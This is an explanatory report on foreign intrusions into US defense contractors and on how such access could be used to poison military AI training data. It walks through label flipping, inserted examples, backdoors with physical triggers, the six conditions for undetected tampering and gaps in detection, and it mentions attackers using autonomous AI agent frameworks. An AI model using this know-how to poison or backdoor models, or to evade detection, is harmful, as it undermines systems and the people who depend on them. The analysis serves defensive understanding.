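# Defense contractor intrusions and tampering with military AI training data

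## Contractors, training data and the difference between theft and tampering

The United States military buys its weapons, and much of its software, from private companies. Foreign intruders have repeatedly broken into those companies' networks and copied weapons data. Some of the same companies now collect, label and store the data used to train military artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Copying a file and changing it take different permissions and do different damage, so past thefts alone do not show whether intruders could use the same access to change what a military model learns.

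### The companies and the information they hold

The defense industrial base consists of the companies and other organizations that design, make and maintain equipment and software for the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) includes small businesses, university laboratories and multinational corporations, whose products range from aircraft carriers to laptops. Estimates of the base's size differ widely because they count different things. An industry association counted nearly 60,000 companies in the United States in 2021, with about 1.1 million employees. *Defense Industrial Base Sector*, a page from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gives a worldwide figure of more than 100,000 companies, plus their subcontractors. The Department expected its 2025 contractor cybersecurity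 rule to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*.

The Defense Department signs a contract with a prime contractor, such as Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman. The prime keeps part of the work and hires subcontractors for the rest, and they hire suppliers of their own. The Congressional Research Service cites a Defense Department count in which the number of aerospace and defense primes fell from 51 to 5 after the early 1990s. There are many more firms in the lower tiers, and the Department has no direct contract with most of them.

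Contractors pass technical information down to their suppliers, because a shop that machines a part needs the drawing. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) places the system's true vulnerabilities in these lower tiers rather than among the well-known prime contractors. Global Security Review's commentary *Quiet Warfare* (2026) adds that one compromised vendor can give an intruder access to several programs at once. Skadden's *DoD Finalizes DFARS Cybersecurity Certification Rule* (2025) explains that much of the checking falls to the primes, which must verify that their subcontractors comply with the Department's cybersecurity requirements.

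Federal law sorts information into levels. Information is classified if an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act requires agencies to mark it and protect it against unauthorized disclosure. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the next level down. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines it as unclassified information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The rule binds federal agencies directly and contractors through the agreements they sign. Other unclassified information has no such controls, but it is not necessarily public.

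A stolen CUI document is still CUI, because CUI becomes public only when the responsible agency officially releases it. The definition also excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems if it neither came from an agency nor was made for one. For example, wildfire images that a company gathers for its own commercial product are not CUI, at least until the company does that work on an agency's behalf.

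These levels mostly reflect the harm that could result if the wrong person read something, which can be quite different from the harm if that person changed it. A public collection of wildfire images contains no secrets, but errors that someone planted in it could still affect any model trained on it.

### How a model learns to recognize a launch

In missile warning, for example, a person or a piece of software has to decide which detections are missiles. American warning satellites carry infrared sensors, which pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust but also other sources of heat. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Defense Support Program satellites, which the Space Force retired in September 2026 after more than half a century of service, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

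Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies only about five real events a month. A Space Systems Command team proposed a machine-learning program that would judge each track (a series of detections that seem to belong to one object) by dozens of features, including its motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found that the program could cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real events.

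The contractor Northrop Grumman builds the software. The trade outlet C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the company trains it on real-world data and adds new foreign weapons to the training as they appear, and that a human operator still makes the final decision about each track. The Space Force planned to accept the program by early 2025. It is not clear from public reporting whether it did, although Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron had accepted other new ground software for infrared missile warning in September 2025.

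The Department wants more tools of this kind. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request for software that would combine radar, satellite and intelligence data into alerts, some for human analysts and some for automated systems. It also reports that two contractors have teamed up with AI firms on missile defense, BAE with Scale AI and Northrop Grumman with Camgian.

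A simplified version of the Space Force's sorter is enough to show how such a model learns. Imagine a model that receives one infrared track at a time and gives one of two answers, "launch" or "not a launch". Its developers would build it by supervised learning, in which, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define it, a model learns to predict explicit labels that people have often written. (Their report is a catalog of attacks on AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.) Each track is an example. The answer attached to it is its label. The labeled examples from which the model learns make up the training set, of which a few invented rows might look like this:

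| Track | What the sensor recorded | Correct label | Label after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heat source climbs steeply and speeds up for several minutes | Launch | Launch |
| B | Heat source spreads slowly across the ground for two days | Not a launch | Not a launch |
| C | Hot plume rises above a mountain and stays there | Not a launch | Not a launch |
| D | Heat source climbs at a shallow angle and burns out early | Launch | Not a launch |

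The model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. The training program feeds in track A, compares the model's answer with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for every track, usually many times. The model learns whatever pattern best reproduces the labels, without anyone writing a rule that a steep climb means a missile. The labels are its only source for what "launch" means.

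Developers then need to check whether the pattern holds for tracks the model was not trained on, so they set aside some labeled examples before training as a test set. With 1,200 false alarms for each real event, a model that classified every track as "not a launch" would be right more than 99.9% of the time and would miss every missile. Testers therefore have to count missed launches separately from false alarms, as the proof-of-concept study did. They also have to trust the labels in the test set, which can be altered like any other data in a file.

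### Reading the data and changing it

Security specialists distinguish between two properties that an intruder can break: confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity, which means that nobody has changed it without authority.

Suppose an intruder copies the whole launch training set without altering it. The contractor still trains on the same tracks and labels, and the model turns out as good as it would have been without the theft. The loss is still serious, because a foreign government has learned how its missiles look to American sensors and might use that knowledge to design a missile or flight path that the model handles badly.

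An intruder could instead copy nothing and change the labels on track D and every other track from the same type of missile. The file would open as before and hold the same number of rows. Training would run without an error message because the program cannot detect wrong labels. The finished model might then put that missile in the same class as a wildfire. Testers would see the misses if the intruder left the test set alone and it held enough tracks of that missile. If the intruder changed the test labels too, each miss would count as a correct answer.

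The contractor may not notice either intrusion, because a copied file stays where it was and an edited one looks much like the earlier version. Any evidence of copying is in network and access records. Evidence of an edit may also be there, or someone may find it by comparing the file with an older copy.

After a theft, the contractor cannot make a foreign government forget what it has read. It can undo tampering completely by restoring a clean copy of the data and retraining the model, but only if it discovers the tampering and knows which copy is clean.

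An altered dataset does not always produce a bad model. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "integrity violation" for a later stage, when an attacker gets an AI system to produce the outputs the attacker wants. A few changed labels might compromise the integrity of the data but barely affect the model. The number of changes an attacker needs depends on the model, the data and the attacker's aim. Rare classes look the most vulnerable. If the 100,000 tracks in the Space Force study had followed the operational ratio, fewer than 100 would have been real events, though Sodders does not give the actual mix.

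### Forms of data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate changing of training data or labels so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Against the launch model it could take three forms:

- The intruder changes labels, as with track D.
- The intruder changes or adds examples, for instance by inserting invented tracks that blur the difference between a missile and a fire.
- The intruder plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, so that the model recognizes missiles normally until one flies with, say, a particular flicker in its exhaust.

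In practice these overlap, since attackers often plant a backdoor by changing both examples and labels. Vassilev and colleagues trace the method to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choosing. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor because the test images don't contain the patch.

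A missile would have to produce its signal physically, in view of a real sensor, which is much harder than editing pixels. Physical signals are possible in other settings, and later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as the signal against facial recognition systems.

Changing labels takes the least skill. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker who controls the labels can flip them to attack a small set of chosen targets effectively, so most research addresses the harder case in which the attacker cannot change the labels. An intruder with write access to a contractor's labeled dataset would have the easier task. Standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases "notoriously challenging to defend against".

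### What has happened and what is inferred

Many thefts of weapons data from defense contractors have been documented over many years. Researchers have long demonstrated data poisoning in the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006 and list later ones against spam filters, network intrusion detectors, malware classifiers and image recognition.

The link between contractor intrusions and tampering with military training data is an inference. No public case shows a foreign intruder altering the training data of an American military model, at a contractor or anywhere else. Defense writers still treat it as a current threat. Global Security Review lists data manipulation alongside theft among the pressures on the defense industrial base, but gives no incident.

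The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI, and warns that they could do the same in return. The article is advocacy and offers no evidence that anyone has done this. Conti expects the best results from a compromised engineer inside the adversary's program, which counts against network intrusion as the route, but he also calls using an insider the most difficult and riskiest method.

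The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried to tamper with training data. A skillful edit might go unnoticed, and a government that found one in a missile warning program would have good reason to keep quiet. But there would also be no public case if nobody had tried, so the lack of one does not support the inference that someone has.

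## What intruders have taken from defense contractors

The best public evidence on intrusions into defense contractors comes from a criminal prosecution, a Senate inquiry and a few government security advisories, which together cover the years since 2008. They describe theft, sometimes file by file, but none describes an intruder changing a contractor's technical data. Several also describe which accounts the intruders used and how long they stayed, details that matter as much for tampering with a training set as for theft.

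### Aircraft designs

Su Bin was a Chinese businessman in Canada. His small company, Lode-Tech, specialized in aircraft cable harnesses, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. He admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to break into American companies' computers, including Boeing's in Orange County, California, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. The two were Chinese military officers. A federal judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison in 2016.

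The officers did the hacking, and Su, who knew the industry, told them what to steal. An officer would break into a company's network and email Su a list of the files and folders he could reach. Su picked the ones he wanted, the officer copied them, and Su translated some into Chinese. The conspirators also wrote reports on what they stole for a department of the Chinese military's general staff. One file listing that Su highlighted and sent back was 1,467 pages long, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).

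The hackers took documents on the C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The number of files is unclear. The Register (2014) reported that the hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17, totaling 65 gigabytes. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations repeats that figure as fact, while prosecutors cited one officer's claim of 85,000. Security Affairs reported that an FBI agent cautioned that the hackers might have exaggerated their success. The theft itself is not in doubt, because Su admitted exchanging emails that showed it.

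The Justice Department says the officers used techniques to avoid detection, but its announcement does not explain how they got in, what access rights they held or how investigators caught them. At a minimum they could list and copy files, and there is no public sign that they changed any. The lack of such evidence is more informative here than in most cases, because prosecutors had the conspirators' emails about what to take, why it mattered and what it was worth. Su wanted to sell the data and had no obvious reason to corrupt Boeing's copy.

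### Passwords and source code

US Transportation Command relies on private companies to move American troops and supplies around the world. Airlines, for example, provide more than 90% of the Defense Department's capacity to move passengers. In 2013 a Senate committee began to examine how much the command knew about intrusions into these companies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, released in 2014, counted about 50 successful intrusions and other incidents in the year beginning June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled and patient intruders who often work for a foreign government. The committee said that all of these came from China and that the command knew of two of them.

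Between 2008 and 2010 the Chinese military took emails, documents, user accounts, passwords and source code from one contractor. From an airline it took flight details, login credentials and passwords. In 2012 it got into several systems aboard a commercial ship that the command had hired. According to the committee, the suspected way into another airline was phishing, with a fraudulent email that probably led someone to download malicious software.

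Stolen passwords and source code can be used for tampering as well as spying. A working password lets an intruder return later under the guise of a legitimate employee. Source code can reveal where a program keeps its records and what checks it runs on them, which would help someone trying to alter those records.

The committee also asked 11 contractors about intrusions in early 2013. Eight knew of none, though the committee noted that this did not prove there had been none. The other three had found 32 intrusions that year, 24 of them at one company. Advanced persistent threats were behind 11 of the 32, and Transportation Command had heard of one of those 11. One contractor told the Defense Department's cyber crime center about its intrusions between four and nearly seven months after discovering them.

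The Senate Armed Services Committee worried about interference at least as much as theft. It was concerned that a foreign government might gain a foothold in an airline's network in peacetime and use it to delay American forces in a crisis. The committee quoted the Defense Department's view that stealing information and attacking a network take similar access and skills. That view concerns what China could do, but the incidents the committee lists are thefts and footholds. The committee worked from what companies and agencies had already reported, so it had little chance of finding an alteration they had missed.

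### Sensor data and email

In June 2018 *The Washington Post* reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into a Navy contractor's network that January and February and taken 614 gigabytes of data. Much of the data concerned Sea Dragon, a secretive project to combine an existing weapon with an existing Navy platform. The hackers also took signals and sensor data, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. The contractor worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center and kept the files on an unclassified network, although officials told the newspaper the files were highly sensitive. The newspaper relied on unnamed officials and did not name the company or say how the hackers got in or what access rights they had.

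Of the thefts described here, this one probably comes closest to a theft of training data. An electronic warfare library typically holds reference signals that an operator or a program compares with what a sensor picks up. A labeled training set serves much the same purpose. There is no public evidence that the Navy trained a model on the stolen files, but the contractor did keep sensitive sensor data where foreign hackers could reach it.

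In February 2022 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA jointly warned that Russian state hackers had been breaking into cleared defense contractors since at least January 2020. Cleared contractors are companies the Defense Department allows to handle classified information. The hackers used ordinary methods: phishing, guessing weak passwords and exploiting software that companies had not updated. In several cases they kept access for at least six months and repeatedly took email and documents. They took sensitive but unclassified information, some of it under export control.

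In one of these intrusions, the Russians had the login of a global administrator, the most powerful kind of account in Microsoft 365, a cloud service for email and documents. They used it to let an existing application read all of the company's SharePoint pages, where staff shared documents, and its users' mailboxes. Read access was enough to steal the data, but a global administrator can generally also grant permission to change or delete it, so the intruders seem to have had more power over the files than they used.

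### A year inside one defense company

The most detailed record of what intruders do inside a contractor is *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information*, an advisory that CISA and two other agencies published in October 2022. It concerns one unnamed defense company. CISA concluded that several groups had probably been inside the company's network, some of them for a long time.

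The first intruders got into the company's email server by mid-January 2021, though CISA could not establish how. Within four hours they were using an administrator's account and searching mailboxes. They came back in early February with the same account. A few days later they spent three days exploring the network and collecting files from shared drives, including sensitive information about contracts. They packed the files into archives, split the archives into pieces of about three megabytes, and left the pieces on the email server to send out later.

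In March intruders exploited four flaws in the email software and installed 17 web shells, small programs through which an outsider can send commands to a server. From late July to mid-October they used a custom tool, CovalentStealer, to take the remaining sensitive files. It searched shared folders for certain types of files and uploaded encrypted copies to a Microsoft OneDrive folder. It ran at set times so the uploads would blend in with normal traffic.

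CISA's responders began work in November 2021, about ten months after the first known access. The NSA says specialists discovered the intrusion during a hunt, a search of the network for intruders who may already be inside. The intruders still kept some access until mid-January 2022, probably by logging in with legitimate credentials.

Besides the administrator's account, the intruders used one that belonged to a former employee and was evidently still active. They also took over a service account that the company had created for its multifunction office machines, and gave it a new role that allowed access to other people's mailboxes.

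These intruders came to steal, but they could also alter files on at least some of the company's machines, and they used that ability to hide the theft. They deleted their own archives, forcing the deletion even of read-only files, and deleted or modified other traces of their presence. They disguised a file-packing program by giving it the name of a different product. They also shut down a program that was probably a security tool, though CISA could not work out which one. CISA describes no change to the company's own documents, and the intruders may not have been able to make one, because the account that read the contract files might have had permission only to read that drive.

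### Intrusions since 2025

In July 2025 hackers began a broad campaign against SharePoint servers that organizations hosted themselves. Microsoft attributed part of it to three groups based in China. One victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Its parent, the Energy Department, said the attack affected only a very small number of systems, and journalists reported at the time that no classified information was known to have been lost.

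The agency is not part of the Defense Department, but it works through contractors much as the department does. The trade outlet CSO reported in October 2025 that foreign hackers had also used SharePoint flaws to get into the agency's Honeywell-run plant in Kansas City, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons.

The SharePoint flaw let intruders run programs on the server without logging in, which is usually enough to change the documents stored there. They could also steal the server's cryptographic keys and use them to get back in after its owner had installed Microsoft's fix. Public accounts of the nuclear agency's case include no reports of altered documents.

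Broader surveys suggest that pressure on contractors is growing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base*, published in February 2026, describes constant operations by states and criminals. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* lists China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the states responsible, and suppliers and individual employees among the targets. Page (2026) reported from the same findings that spies are paying more attention to firms that develop new battlefield technology. Some of those firms presumably hold training data, since much of that technology relies on machine learning, but being targeted does not mean they lost any of it.

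In November 2026 two security teams described attacks in which AI did much of the work. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) that attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework for running AI agents, to break into targets in those sectors autonomously. Four days later, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Matthews's *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026), Google had seen a framework of the same name in intrusions aimed at organizations including some in the US aerospace sector.

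Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers were still going after known, unfixed flaws, but with much greater speed and scale. The more important change for tampering may come after the break-in. Su had to go through a 1,467-page list to decide which files mattered. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers now use AI platforms to analyze what they steal. Such tools could presumably also search a contractor's network for a labeled dataset and work out its format, though there is no public report of anyone doing this.

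### The breach of the Air Force's Cloud One

Cloud One, the Air Force's flagship cloud computing service, is a government platform rather than a contractor's network. Air Force programs use it to run software and store data. On November 27, 2026, Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported that hackers had broken into it, possibly endangering a large amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data. The intrusion was discovered during upgrade work, according to iTnews' *Hackers breach US Air Force's flagship computing platform* (2026).

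The breach did not affect any mission-critical or classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026). If that early assessment holds, it rules out the worst kinds of loss. It leaves open whether the hackers changed anything in the unclassified systems they reached, and an unclassified training set can still matter. The White House's National Security Council and Homeland Security Council are involved in the investigation, and it is too early to count Cloud One as a case of either theft or tampering.

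### The contractor cases compared

In the table, "unclear" means the public accounts described above do not resolve the question. The table includes the nuclear agency because contractors run its plants.

| Case | Way in and rights held | Length of access | What they took | How it came to light | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing and others (Su Bin) | Way in unclear; could list and copy files | Campaign lasted from October 2008 to March 2014 | Documents on the C-17, F-22 and F-35 | Unclear; the FBI investigated | None reported |
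| Transportation Command contractors | Suspected phishing in one case; otherwise unclear | Up to two years or so at one company; otherwise unclear | Email, passwords, source code, flight details | Reports by companies and agencies, which the Senate collected | None reported |
| Navy contractor (Sea Dragon) | Unclear | January and February 2018 | 614 gigabytes, including signals and sensor data | Unclear | None reported |
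| Cleared contractors (Russian campaign) | Phishing, weak passwords, old software; a global administrator's account in one case | At least six months in several cases | Email and export-controlled documents | Unclear | None reported |
| Unnamed defense company | Way in unknown; administrator, service and former employee's accounts | About a year, from January 2021 | Contract files and email | Hunt on the network | Deleted and modified traces; no reported change to company documents |
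| Nuclear weapons agency | SharePoint flaw; could run programs on the server | Began in July 2025; end unclear | No known loss of classified data | During the wider SharePoint campaign | None reported |
| US aerospace sector | AI framework Cairn; rights unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Google's threat research | Unclear |

### Accounts, time and late discovery

The most worrying feature these intrusions share is the use of valid accounts. An intruder who logs in as an employee can do whatever that employee can do, and the company's systems will record it as the employee's work. An employee may only be able to read a folder of finished drawings, but people who build a training set have to be able to change it, so an account stolen from one of them would be more dangerous.

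The length of the stays matters because tampering takes more preparation than theft. A thief can copy everything and sort it later. Someone who wants to change labels unnoticed has to find the right dataset, understand its format and decide which examples to change. They could do most of that outside the network by stealing the data, studying it and then returning. Several of the intruders described above returned, including those at the unnamed company, who were active in each month from January to April 2021 and again from July to October. They returned to take more files, but the same pattern of access would suit tampering.

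This also means that a theft could be the first stage of tampering. A contractor that discovers someone has copied a training set should work out what the thief now knows and also check whether the thief returned.

Long stays do not always mean constant access, however. The dates in the Su case cover a conspiracy against several companies, and the officers may have been inside Boeing's network for only part of that time. CISA's year covers more than one group. Investigators are also more likely to publish a detailed account of a serious intrusion than of one that a company stopped on the first day, which probably makes the typical stay look longer than it is. But the record omits intruders who are still undetected, which has the opposite effect.

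Altered data has more time to spread when an intrusion is discovered late. If an intruder edits a dataset in February and a contractor trains a model on it in March, finding the intruder in November may be too late to keep the errors out of the model. The contractor would then have to trace which models had used the dataset. The intrusion at the unnamed company followed roughly that timeline, but the intruders were stealing contract files, and there is no indication that the company held any training data.

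### What investigators look for

Investigators can notice stolen data much more easily than altered data. CovalentStealer had to send files out of the network, and the earlier thieves left archives on the email server, both signs that a specialist knows to look for. Changing a label in place creates no archive and sends nothing out except the intruder's commands.

CISA's list of ways to detect similar intruders includes checking for logins from unusual places, odd use of dormant or administrator accounts, unauthorized software, suspicious commands and unexpected changes to user accounts. Some of these signs would also expose an intruder who had come to edit files, but the list does not include comparing a company's documents or datasets with a known good copy.

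Intruders also destroy evidence, as they did at the unnamed company. CISA could not determine how they first got in or which program they shut down. An investigation that cannot answer such basic questions probably cannot confirm that every file on a shared drive is unchanged.

Some companies would not know which files to check. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes a prime contractor that thought it had to report intrusions into only one network, which a subcontractor ran. When the committee asked, the company found contract documents on several subcontractors' networks and on its own systems. Transportation Command's contracts required companies to report the manipulation of Defense Department data as well as its theft, but a company can report only the manipulation it notices. The command received two intrusion reports of any kind in almost three years from the contractors under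 that requirement.

Courts have their own reasons to concentrate on theft. In Su's case, the recommended sentence depended partly on the value of what he stole, so neither side needed to ask whether Boeing's own copies were still correct. Prosecutors valued seven C-17 technical manuals at about $1.9 million, based on the cost of producing them, while the defense's expert valued them at about $742,000.

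The lack of any report of altered data is stronger evidence that none was altered if investigators were likely to find an alteration and make it public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intruders alter data in 5% of cases like these. If investigators would find and report an alteration 90% of the time, the lack of a report lowers the probability of alteration in a particular case from 5% to about 0.5%. If they would do so only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 4.5%. The Su case is probably closer to the first scenario, because prosecutors could read the conspirators' email. The intrusion at the unnamed company is probably closer to the second.

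## Where contractors hold training data and what changing it would take

An intruder who wants to change what a military model learns needs edit access to the right file before the model trains on it. Several organizations may have handled the file by then. The best public example is Project Maven, which the Defense Department founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. It now trains models to find objects in satellite and drone imagery. Missile-warning programs are more secret, but the main companies involved are known, as are a few details of how they use AI.

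### Project Maven's labeling contracts

Maven includes image-recognition models and the Maven Smart System, a platform on which military users see the models' findings and plan strikes. Palantir is the platform's main software company, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Department had raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract for the platform by $795 million. The models come from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies. The models and the platform were split between different offices in 2022, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

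The labels matter more here than the platform. Maven's vision models "rely heavily on robust data labeling" (NGA 2024), and NGA buys much of that labeling from companies. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists a one-year, $24 million contract with Scale AI for Maven labels, dated July 29, 2024. On September 25, 2025, NGA awarded Enabled Intelligence a labeling contract called Sequoia, which is worth up to $708.3 million and can run for up to seven years.

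Enabled Intelligence, a startup founded in 2020, specializes in labeling for classified systems. Its partners on Sequoia include BAE Systems and Vantor, the satellite imagery company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. Sequoia also covers other NGA programs, other parts of the Defense Department and models that work with text, so an error in one supplier's labels could end up in many models.

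### From the sensor to the trained model

NGA posted the full Sequoia request on a classified website, so many working details are secret. Some of what follows is inferred from how labeling projects normally run.

Government satellites and drones collect much of the imagery, which normally goes onto classified government networks. Commercial satellite companies also collect imagery and keep the originals on their own systems. In August 2024, NGA gave Maxar Intelligence a contract worth about $359 million for a web service that delivers commercial imagery. Few people have reason to edit images at this stage, but storage administrators generally can.

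NGA then either sends the contractor a copy or lets the contractor's staff work on a government system. Which of these Sequoia uses is not public. This matters because an intruder in the contractor's network might be able to edit a copy stored there, but could not edit files that exist only on NGA's machines.

Before labeling starts, someone at NGA or the contractor cleans the data by removing duplicates and damaged images and converting the rest to one format. This person needs write access to the whole collection. Cleaning programs routinely delete or change thousands of files at once, so a malicious deletion would probably be harder to notice during cleaning than at any later stage.

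Labelers mark and name the objects in each image, so they need permission to write labels, though a well-designed system limits each person to their assigned images. Enabled Intelligence labels images with its own software, EI Engine. It has an on-site SCIF (a space the government has approved for handling highly classified information), and its team consists entirely of US employees. Its labelers handle "unclassified, sensitive, and classified data" and must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, according to the company's job advertisement, *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*. The company presumably keeps the classified data on a separate network, so an outside intruder would find the unclassified data easiest to reach.

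Some labels come from sources other than hired labelers. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes plans to turn more of its analysts' recorded observations into labels, feed more of their comments back to the models, and explore synthetic labels. Users of the Maven Smart System, who number roughly 80,000 by CSIS's estimate, can also check AI-generated labels. It is not public whether their corrections go back into training. If they do, many accounts can add labels, though presumably few can change other people's labels.

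In the quality review, a second labeler or a senior analyst checks some or all of the labels and corrects mistakes, so reviewers can usually change other people's work. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as NGA's director, expected clever adversaries to "confound some of the training data" but trusted analysts with decades of experience to notice quickly, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. Those analysts would surely notice a tank labeled as a bus, but only if they looked at that image, and they would miss any change made after the review.

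The approved dataset goes into storage at NGA, at the contractor or at both. NGA plans a common platform to manage labels, models and detections. One platform is easier to guard and monitor than many scattered copies, but an administrator's account on it would give access to far more data.

The training program only needs read access to the dataset. However, the engineers who run it often work from their own copy, which they filter and rearrange and can change freely. The model could therefore learn from an altered copy even if the master copy is clean.

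Users then receive the finished model or its detections, usually without the dataset. NGA also intends to supply models to the military services for autonomous systems. Editing a label at this point does not change a model already in use. But developers later add examples and retrain, which gives a late intruder another chance. An altered label that nobody has found will also go into each new version.

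### Missile-warning companies and their use of AI

The last Defense Support Program satellites have been retired, and the Space Force now relies on a newer infrared constellation, with several more on the way. Lockheed Martin is building next-generation satellites with a sensor payload from RTX (Albon, 2024, *Missile warning payload delay could push back 2025 launch plans*). BAE Systems is building satellites for medium orbit and hired MDA Space to supply antennas (Jewett, 2026, *MDA Space to Supply Antennas to BAE Systems for Epoch 2*).

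The largest recent awards are for satellites in low orbit. On December 19, 2025, the Space Development Agency (2025), part of the Space Force, announced agreements worth about $3.5 billion for 72 satellites. Lockheed Martin's agreement is worth up to $1.1 billion, L3Harris's $843 million, Rocket Lab's $805 million and Northrop Grumman's $764 million. Each company will build and operate 18 satellites.

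Most suppliers to these programs probably hold no training data. An antenna maker, for instance, has no obvious need for labeled data on missile launches. The companies to watch are those that write software to turn sensor readings into warnings.

Some of that software runs in orbit. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the low-orbit satellites are meant to work. A processor on board picks out possible missiles from the raw infrared images. It joins these detections into tracks that record an object's position, motion and brightness, then converts each track into a standard message and sends it to the ground. A trained model could do part of this job, but GAO does not say whether one does.

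More is public about the ground software. A company called SciTec won contracts in August 2022 and March 2023 to write the programs that process data from missile-warning sensors, as part of a larger Space Force program called FORGE. On April 24, 2025, SciTec won another $259 million to develop the underlying platform, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*. In September 2025, a missile-warning squadron accepted a delivery that included SciTec's processing software.

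In its marketing, SciTec (2025) says it uses AI and machine learning at every level of its software ("AI/ML throughout the stack") and that they help detect stealthier threats sooner. David Simenc, a SciTec vice president, used nearly the same words in a sponsored Breaking Defense interview, *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning* (2024), and added that he could not go into detail. Space Systems Command did not mention AI when it announced the $259 million award.

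By the company's account, the operational system therefore includes some machine learning. There is no public information on which decisions the models make, what data they learned from, who labeled it or how often SciTec retrains them. SciTec says it can now deliver improvements continuously, but these could be ordinary code changes. Northrop Grumman's program for sorting tracks is the only one whose training data is publicly known in broad outline.

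Simenc said that SciTec's engineers have to work on-site in classified spaces and that they test the software on simulated data from sensors not yet in orbit. The government has unlimited rights to the software and holds the build systems, test equipment and documentation it would need to reproduce SciTec's work. Simenc did not say whether those holdings include the training data. If they do, the government can check the contractor's copy against its own.

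### Six conditions for successful tampering

A thief can succeed with any readable copy of a file. Someone who wants to corrupt a model through its training data needs all of the following:

1. **Access to the copy used for training.** Changing an old copy on a shared drive achieves nothing if the engineers train from another one. The thieves described earlier reached mailboxes, shared drives and, in the Navy contractor's case, sensor data. No public account puts them in a system where a company trained a military model.

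2. **Write access.** This looks more attainable. Intruders held a global administrator's account at one contractor and could alter at least some files at the unnamed defense company, though perhaps not the ones they came to steal.

3. **Knowledge of the format and the task.** An intruder has to know how the file records a launch and which examples to change. Stolen data and source code would help, and a foreign missile program would know better than the contractor what its own missiles look like. Su Bin supplied this kind of expertise for the theft of aircraft designs.

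4. **The right timing.** The change has to come after the last step that would overwrite it and before training or retraining. Intruders who stayed for six months or a year may well have been present for some company's training run, if any of their victims trained models. Training schedules are rarely public, so a short stay would require luck or inside knowledge.

5. **No later comparison with a clean copy.** Theft cases are little help here, since a thief doesn't care whether the victim has a backup. The outcome depends on whether the contractor keeps an untouched copy and whether anyone compares the two.

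6. **No log that gives the change away.** The intruders at the unnamed company destroyed some evidence, yet CISA could still reconstruct much of what they did. A log entry under a valid employee's name may look innocent, and even a suspicious entry is useless until someone reads it.

Each requirement makes success less likely, but the chances cannot simply be multiplied, because one account may meet several requirements at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder had an even chance of meeting each of the six requirements independently. The chance of meeting them all would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Now suppose that one administrator's account provided the training copy, write access and control of the logs. If the intruder had an even chance of getting that account and of meeting each of the other three requirements, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 16, or about 6%. Contractors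 can prevent this overlap by giving control of the data, the logs and the backups to different people.

### Fingerprints, histories and spare copies

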